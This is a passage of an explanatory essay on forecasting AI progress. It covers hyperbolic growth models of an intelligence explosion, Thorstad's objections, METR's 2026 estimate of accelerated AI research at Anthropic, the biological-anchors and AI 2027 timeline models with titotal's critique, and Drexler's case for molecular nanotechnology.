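d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*^(1 + *ε*), with *ε* greater than 0

then the percentage growth rate rises as *x* rises. The solution is

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) / (1 − *t*/*T*)^(1/*ε*), where *T* = 1/(*ε* × *g*)

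and *g* is the growth rate at the start. When *t* reaches *T*, the formula divides by zero and *x* is infinite. With *g* at 10% a year and *ε* at 1, this happens after ten years. At first the two kinds of growth look alike. After one year, both quantities are about 1.1 times their starting size. After nine years the exponential one has grown 2.5-fold and the other tenfold, and a little under eleven months later the second has grown a hundredfold.

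Growth of the second kind with *ε* = 1 is called hyperbolic, though people often use the word for the whole family. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that hyperbolic growth is the most common model of an intelligence explosion. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

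Chalmers describes a version based on speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this somewhere. A forecast depends on how far growth gets before then, and he thinks the limits are probably far above human abilities.

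### The condition for software

Could better software alone cause an explosion, with no increase in the number of chips? Let *C* be capability, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *E* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

*C* = *E*^*r*

so that *r* is how many times capability doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If AI does the research, effort per year is proportional to capability, which gives

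d*E*/d*t* = *k* × *C* = *k* × *E*^*r*

This has the same form as the earlier equation, with *r* in place of 1 + *ε*. To double capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), while the effort available each year doubles. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
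|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 years |

Progress accelerates only when *r* is greater than 1. At 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. At 0.8, the percentage growth rate would keep falling, but there would still be a thousandfold gain in 25 years.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly asks what returns come from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. Good's argument shows that such reinvestment is possible, but it doesn't give a value for *r*, and the forecast changes completely depending on whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1.

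### The appeal to economic history

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each new period as in the one before. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within a century, in which the economy would double in days. But the pattern rests on only two transitions, so it could easily be a coincidence.

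In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single continuous curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, using a superexponential model with random shocks. The model's central projection reaches infinity in about 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that long-run growth may be less stable than it looks. World growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades just before, although the curve predicts that it should speed up.

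The older numbers are also unreliable. Nobody kept national accounts in the ancient world, and few societies counted their people. Researchers often estimate ancient output by multiplying a rough population figure by an income they assume was close to subsistence. The errors are large enough that the estimates could fit either a smooth acceleration or a few sudden jumps. A smooth acceleration would imply that faster growth is already coming, while jumps would show only that growth has changed speed before.

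There is also a plausible explanation for why the acceleration ended. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated this kind of growth and calculated that world population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. That date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. Growth had slowed because richer families chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI would restore this feedback loop, since a company can spend extra income on more chips and run more AI researchers. If this explanation is right, the historical record is evidence that such a loop can accelerate growth, but not that AI will complete one.

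In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in recent data. He reasoned that if cheap computing can replace other inputs, computing's share of the economy should rise, more income should go to owners of capital, and productivity and wages should grow ever faster. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Because his data end before ChatGPT, they are weak evidence about the effects of current AI, but stronger evidence that falling computing costs had not already set off explosive growth by then.

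### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that machines may reach human intelligence and doubts only the growth that would come afterwards. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers' research productivity fell eighteenfold, and they kept Moore's law going by putting much more labor and money into research. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI won't remove it.

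He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. For AI, the slow tenth might include building chip factories and power plants.

A third objection is that more computing power may not bring a proportional increase in intelligence. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few people would accept. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

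Thorstad adds that a claim of such extreme growth starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence, and he thinks Chalmers offers too little. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not mean greater design ability.

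### How far the objections reach

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself show that *r* is below 1. In the software model, the percentage gain from one more unit of effort is *r*/*E*, which falls as effort accumulates, whatever the value of *r*. Thorstad's own example provides an estimate of *r* for chips. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled 21.5 times. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is 4.2 doublings. If cumulative effort rose by the same factor, *r* was about 21.5/4.2, or 5, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

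That is far above 1, but it didn't cause an explosion, because chips didn't do the research. The condition assumes that doubling capability doubles research effort. If effort rises only as *C*^*s*, the condition becomes

*r* × *s* > 1

Thorstad's second and third objections are best understood as reasons to think *s* is small. Suppose research needs both AI labor and computing power for experiments, and that output depends on the square root of each. If only the labor increases, *s* is 0.5, and *r* has to be greater than 2. If some essential step can't speed up at all, *s* eventually falls to zero and no value of *r* is high enough.

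The evidence of linear gains is harder to interpret because it depends on the units. Chess ratings, for example, use a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear progress in rating is exponential progress in those odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used for intelligence. The useful question is how much faster research goes, and chess ratings don't measure that.

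Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much for progress only a little beyond current knowledge. A tenfold limit on growth would rule out Bostrom's model, but ten years of AI research in one year could still lead to transformative AI. Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to this smaller claim, although the claim is initially less improbable and easier to test.

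### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Part of the loop has now been running long enough to measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

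METR's estimate of a doubled pace depends on the method:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, based on the doubling and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. They revised their forecasting models because even the most aggressive one had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large from AI by November.

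METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI. The public index scores support an acceleration, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment about its cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had wide access to internal data, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's own announcement.

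After METR's report came out, a pseudonymous blogger argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's faster progress may instead reflect a one-time gain from training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, long before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. In both cases the public scores then seem to follow a new straight line, whereas a strengthening loop should produce an upward curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models.

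METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it attributes most of the *current* speed to AI. The blogger's explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry, because other companies made the same change earlier, but it fits the latest internal models less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out. A single jump to a faster steady pace, as the blogger proposes, remains possible.

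### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI is responsible for the doubling, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

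Finding better algorithms in turn requires labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold. A tenfold increase here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is more useful than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

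Both sides can use this calculation. A tenfold gain in labor would be remarkable, but it produces only a doubling, which means limited computing power and harder ideas are already slowing progress. Cotra's square root is an assumption, the same one that raises the threshold for *r* from 1 to 2.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and that the second is stronger too. Some economists' models implied that extra labor would achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. A doubling without faster growth in compute counts against those models, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. He has raised his estimate of the third link only a little, and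 thinks that whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way".

METR's result therefore supports the part of Good's argument in which better AI makes AI research faster. Research is speeding up even though, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Chalmers had allowed that the loop might start below human level. But his third premise also needs the returns to stay high through many rounds, and nobody has tested that. When AI first adds a large amount of labor, progress speeds up whether *r* is 1.25 or 0.8. The results differ only later, when progress keeps accelerating if *r* is 1.25 but slows if it is 0.8, because ideas get harder to find.

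A better test would hold computing power constant and check whether each equal gain in capability takes less time than the one before. METR found no bottlenecks that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR's figures also come from well-specified tasks, and if AI improves mainly at work a computer can grade, research could stall on choosing which problems to study. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

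### Forecasts made before the measurement

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) about a larger speedup. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, using twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much counts as a fourfold increase.

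The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR's later finding doesn't settle which group was closer, because it concerns a doubling at one company over about a year, on a different measure, while the question requires a tripling for two years. Those two years would have to begin by the start of 2027 to meet the deadline. Still, a forecaster who gave 8% because AI seemed unlikely to speed up research soon now has a good reason to raise that estimate.

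The participants also said what they would expect if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed about the speed of progress under that assumption.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. With only 18 participants, these medians are fragile, but the written explanations help show where the groups differed. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy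 use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI at all, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

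## Models built from estimated parts

Disputes about how fast AI will transform the world often involve several unknown quantities, such as how good AI is now, how quickly it improves and how much it speeds up its own development. A forecaster can estimate each quantity separately and combine the estimates in a formula. Because the estimates are uncertain, the forecaster gives each one as a range of values with probabilities.

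Suppose some AI skill has to double 5, 7 or 9 more times to reach a milestone, and each doubling takes 4, 6 or 8 months. If the three values are equally likely in both cases, there are nine equally likely waits:

| Doublings needed | 4 months each | 6 months each | 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 7 | 28 months | 42 months | 56 months |
| 9 | 36 months | 54 months | 72 months |

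The median wait is 40 months. Four of the nine waits are three years or less, so the chance of reaching the milestone within three years is 44%. Real models have more inputs and continuous ranges, so a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast for a given year is the share of runs that reach the milestone by then.

The table treats the two inputs as independent. If a longer distance always came with slower doublings, only the waits of 20, 42 and 72 months would be possible, and the chance of a wait of three years or less would fall to 33%. The simulation only calculates what the forecaster's guesses imply when combined, including guesses about how the inputs are related.

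### Biological anchors

One of the most influential models of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. To forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computing the biggest spender could buy each year.

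She estimated the amount of computing needed by making comparisons with biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a person lives through about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ calculations. At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. She gave these two anchors weights of 5% and 10%, respectively. Most of the remaining weight went to anchors in between, which were estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain.

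Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US output. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Using three years for algorithms, the gap between what is needed and what is affordable closes by

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 doublings a year

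or a factor of ten every 2.7 years. If training needs ten times as much computing, the date is therefore 2.7 years later, or more than four years later once spending has reached its ceiling. The two extreme anchors differ by 17 factors of ten, which amounts to at least 46 years. So Cotra's median of about 2050 depended heavily on the weights she gave the anchors, and she set those by judgment.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation, and that developers might build one by training on short tasks, which takes less computing power. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. Her estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed.

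Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems work so differently that the computing a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI system would need, which depends on methods nobody has invented yet. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had also used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also noted that forecasters have long tended to put advanced AI about 30 years away, and 2050 was 30 years from 2020.

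Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had argued that the report was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. If training on the scale of evolution would work, and might be affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is centuries away. Yudkowsky's objection weakens the report's median more than it weakens this bound. But the bound also assumes that known methods would eventually succeed with enough computing.

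### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* started from METR's task time horizon instead of the brain. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods took a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and projected when it would reach the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at ten years of human work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

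The model gave a weight of about 45% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T*, the time for infinitely many doublings is

*S* = *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + …

The terms after the first are the whole series scaled by 0.9, so *S* = *T* + 0.9*S*, and therefore *S* = 10*T*. The central estimate of *T* was 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the start of 2029.

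This result contains neither the starting horizon nor the target. The next table compares the curve with ordinary exponential growth, leaving out any speedup from AI doing research and counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Target | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
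| 15 minutes | Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last row, the AI starts out 60 billion times worse, and the curve delays its arrival by only eight months.

### titotal's critique

A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out this behavior in June 2025, in a critique of the model and its code. The team replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling slower. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should be on a much earlier and slower part of the curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means the forecast depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the 10%.

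titotal found little support for the 10%, and the original model had no uncertainty about it. With a target of ten years, the wait is 28 months if each doubling takes 15% less time, 37 months at 10%, and 51 months at 5%. Leaving out this uncertainty made the model's range of dates too narrow. Lifland later added it.

The past data could not determine the curve's shape either. METR had measured only 11 models, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Epoch AI later applied a stricter test to other measures of AI progress, comparing how well each candidate curve predicted data not used to fit it.

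The team now relies mostly on conceptual arguments for superexponential growth. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if developers can build one with finite computing, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Another is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task may need little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one. These arguments give some reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but not at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

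titotal also ran the model backward and found that it gave a poor account of the past. The cause was partly a bug. The model multiplied the pace of research by a factor that started at 1.1 and rose to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code used

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

but Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

When run backward in time, the faulty version gave values below 1, which would mean AI had made researchers slower in the past. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. Mowshowitz thinks, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data, but in this case the check exposed a mistake that mattered.

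Parts of the published explanation were also misleading about the code. For the second method, the forecasters looked at a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and then entered their own dates for when AI would master the test. The explanation made it seem that the method used the curve itself. A graph that the team shared widely did not come from the model, and it had a separate bug. The team added clarifications and apologized for the graph, but denied misrepresenting the code.

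The team had offered rewards for finding errors, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After the team made all the corrections and a few improvements of its own, the median from the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait from the publication date nearly doubled, although no surprising development in AI had caused the change.

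### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a shoddy model, and that they should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AI when making this choice is in effect assuming that it won't transform legal work soon. Even a plan meant to work under uncertainty requires some view of which futures are likely enough to prepare for.

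An explicit model also lets other people change the parts they distrust, which they can't do with a hunch. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay responding to titotal, gives an example. Its author found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when running the code. titotal and Johnson could find the bugs only because the team had published its work.

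These are good reasons to build and publish such models, but they don't show how much to trust the results. A model can also do harm if its graphs and code make a guess look like a measurement. The team has since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

In the online discussion of the critique, one defender of *AI 2027* argued that people had misunderstood the model's purpose. According to this defender, the team based its beliefs on broader arguments about AI and used the model to check that those beliefs didn't clash with reasonable assumptions. This fits the history, since the story's date was set using Kokotajlo's median before the team did most of its modeling.

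Passing a check of this kind is evidence only if the model could have failed it. Suppose a model with many adjustable inputs would always allow a date of 2027 if that date is right, and would allow it 90% of the time if it is wrong. Passing the check then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a probability of 20% to less than 22%. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio was probably not much higher, because the team chose so many inputs by judgment. Still, Lifland says the modeling changed his own dates and was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028.

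### The AI Futures Model

The team released a successor, the AI Futures Model, around the end of 2025. It simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI labor combine to produce better AI. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

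The median dates for the Automated Coder changed quickly in 2026:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, citing faster growth in the time horizon, among other reasons.

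By August they had found a measure they liked better than the time horizon. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team extrapolates the part above 1. If *U* is the uplift now, *A* is the uplift with an Automated Coder and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were *U* = 2, *A* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

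The full model can also use the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods (time horizon, uplift and revenue) gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But all three feed into one model with the same assumptions about computing power and research, and the same person chose the inputs for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

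The forecasters also adjust the model's results for things it leaves out. After these adjustments, Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, reached 90% in January 2050, and Lifland in October 2070. People using the same model can still disagree by decades about how long an Automated Coder might take.

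### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how much the result moves. Here it is for the uplift formula, starting from Kokotajlo's result of 21 months:

| Input | Kokotajlo's estimate | Wait with a lower value | Wait with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2 | 33 months (at 1.2) | 13 months (at 4) |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 15 months (at 3.5 months) | 30 months (at 7 months) |
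| Uplift with an Automated Coder | 20 | 16 months (at 10) | 25 months (at 32) |

The present uplift matters most here, even though it is the one input people could measure today. The 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study of software developers. METR thinks the study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the survey because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He cites an estimate of about 1.6 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which would make the wait 25 months.

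Exaggeration would matter less for the doubling time. If staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true gain. Exaggeration would distort the doubling time only if it had grown or shrunk between surveys.

A table like this shows which measurement would improve the forecast most, but not which value is correct. It can also understate the total uncertainty, because several inputs may be wrong at once. For example, the wait is 9 months if the uplift is 4 and doubles every 3.5 months, but 46 months if the uplift is 1.2 and doubles every 7 months.

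Extreme inputs can produce extreme dates in the full model too. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) considered a time horizon that doubles every month, a rate the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model seemed to suggest. With that doubling time and otherwise default settings, the AI Futures Model forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for January 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a doubling time estimated from one or two new models.

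Varying the numbers also can't reveal a mistake in the formula itself. The 2025 team tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 for its RE-Bench curve and found that they made little difference. But all of them were above 1.5, the score the team was forecasting when AI would reach. As titotal pointed out, AI would never have reached that score with a ceiling of 1.4.

### The surprise in November

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which tested the whole model. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI alone. The August version had given that speedup less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

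A single miss isn't always a reason to distrust a forecaster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. But even a year-end horizon above 40 hours would be a miss that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about one time in five.

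A result with a probability below 4% is more informative. Suppose someone was 80% confident that the model had no serious flaw, and thought such a speedup would have a 20% chance if it did have one. The odds in favor of the model fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.04 / 0.20) = 0.8

or a probability of 44%. The 80% and the 20% are invented. METR's estimate could also be wrong, which would make the surprise smaller.

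Lifland and colleagues responded with several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from an extrapolation based on how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them. They also kept the old model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup in November. In the remaining runs, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November figure.

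Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new data if the model contains the cause of the surprise. But it keeps only a few unusual runs, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 with Kokotajlo's August settings. If the cause was something the model left out, those runs match the speedup for the wrong reasons and may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

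All of them nevertheless now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Lifland had thought that his original 2030 median for a superhuman coder looked better than the late 2028 date from the 2025 team's preferred method. By November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, before either date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

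Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for part of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in the computing used for experiments. One model by Greenblatt implies that doubling the usual growth rate of computing for experiments would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, because a company should give its researchers more experiments to run as they become more productive.

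He also doubts the large gains that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to avoid replacing frontier models with an older one, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts into a speedup of only about 1.3. This doesn't refute the Anthropic figure, since the two companies may differ and an older model still helps somewhat, but it shows how much the answer can depend on a survey's wording.

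His other objection concerns the step from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Many people who expect slower progress think this step requires data from outside AI research, which may take a long time to collect. METR studied only the speed of AI research, so its finding gives these people little reason to change their minds about that step.

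## From capable AI to abundance

Even if AI surpasses experts in every field, abundance would depend on which machines are physically possible, how quickly people could develop them, how much the economy would grow, and who would receive the gains. A forecaster can have strong evidence on one of these points and almost none on the others.

### Machines that nobody can build yet

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case that abundance is physically possible. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecular assemblers, machines that would make products by guiding chemical reactions one molecule at a time. He later proposed desktop factories that work this way. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that these factories could make computers, aircraft parts and rolls of solar panels for covering roads, and could bring wealth to the whole world within the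 Earth's limits.

Much of the expected gain comes from making machine parts smaller. Drexler argues that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a factory made of them would produce a million times as much for its weight. His colleague J. Storrs Hall estimated that one kilogram of mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week, because the machines would first make copies of themselves. Hall's estimate appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a skeptical book chapter about Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

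Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that it resembles the first design stage of an ordinary engineering project, but its purpose is to learn what future technology could do. One of his rules is "Ask only questions that current science can answer" (Goodreads, *Radical Abundance Quotes*).

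His favorite example is spaceflight. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rockets that used an equation now named after him:

*v* = *u* × ln(*M*/*m*)

Here *v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *M* is its mass with fuel and *m* is its mass without. Reaching orbit takes a gain of roughly 9 kilometers per second, and a chemical exhaust moves at about 3. The ratio *M*/*m* must be e³, or about 20, so fuel has to make up 95% of the rocket's mass, which leaves very little for engines, tanks and cargo. But if three stages each add 3 kilometers per second and then drop away, the ratio for each burn is only 2.7. Engineers who knew the strength and weight of aluminum could work out that such a rocket would fly long before anyone had the skills to build it.

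Nanotechnology Now quotes Drexler as saying that the method provides "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". For example, if a rocket made of ordinary aluminum can reach orbit, a better one can too. But Tsiolkovsky could not have used his equation to predict that the first satellite would take another 54 years, or that two rival governments would pay for the space race.

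### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article, he pictured a machine that uses a separate tiny finger to control each atom in a reaction. He argued that the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which the two men then argued.

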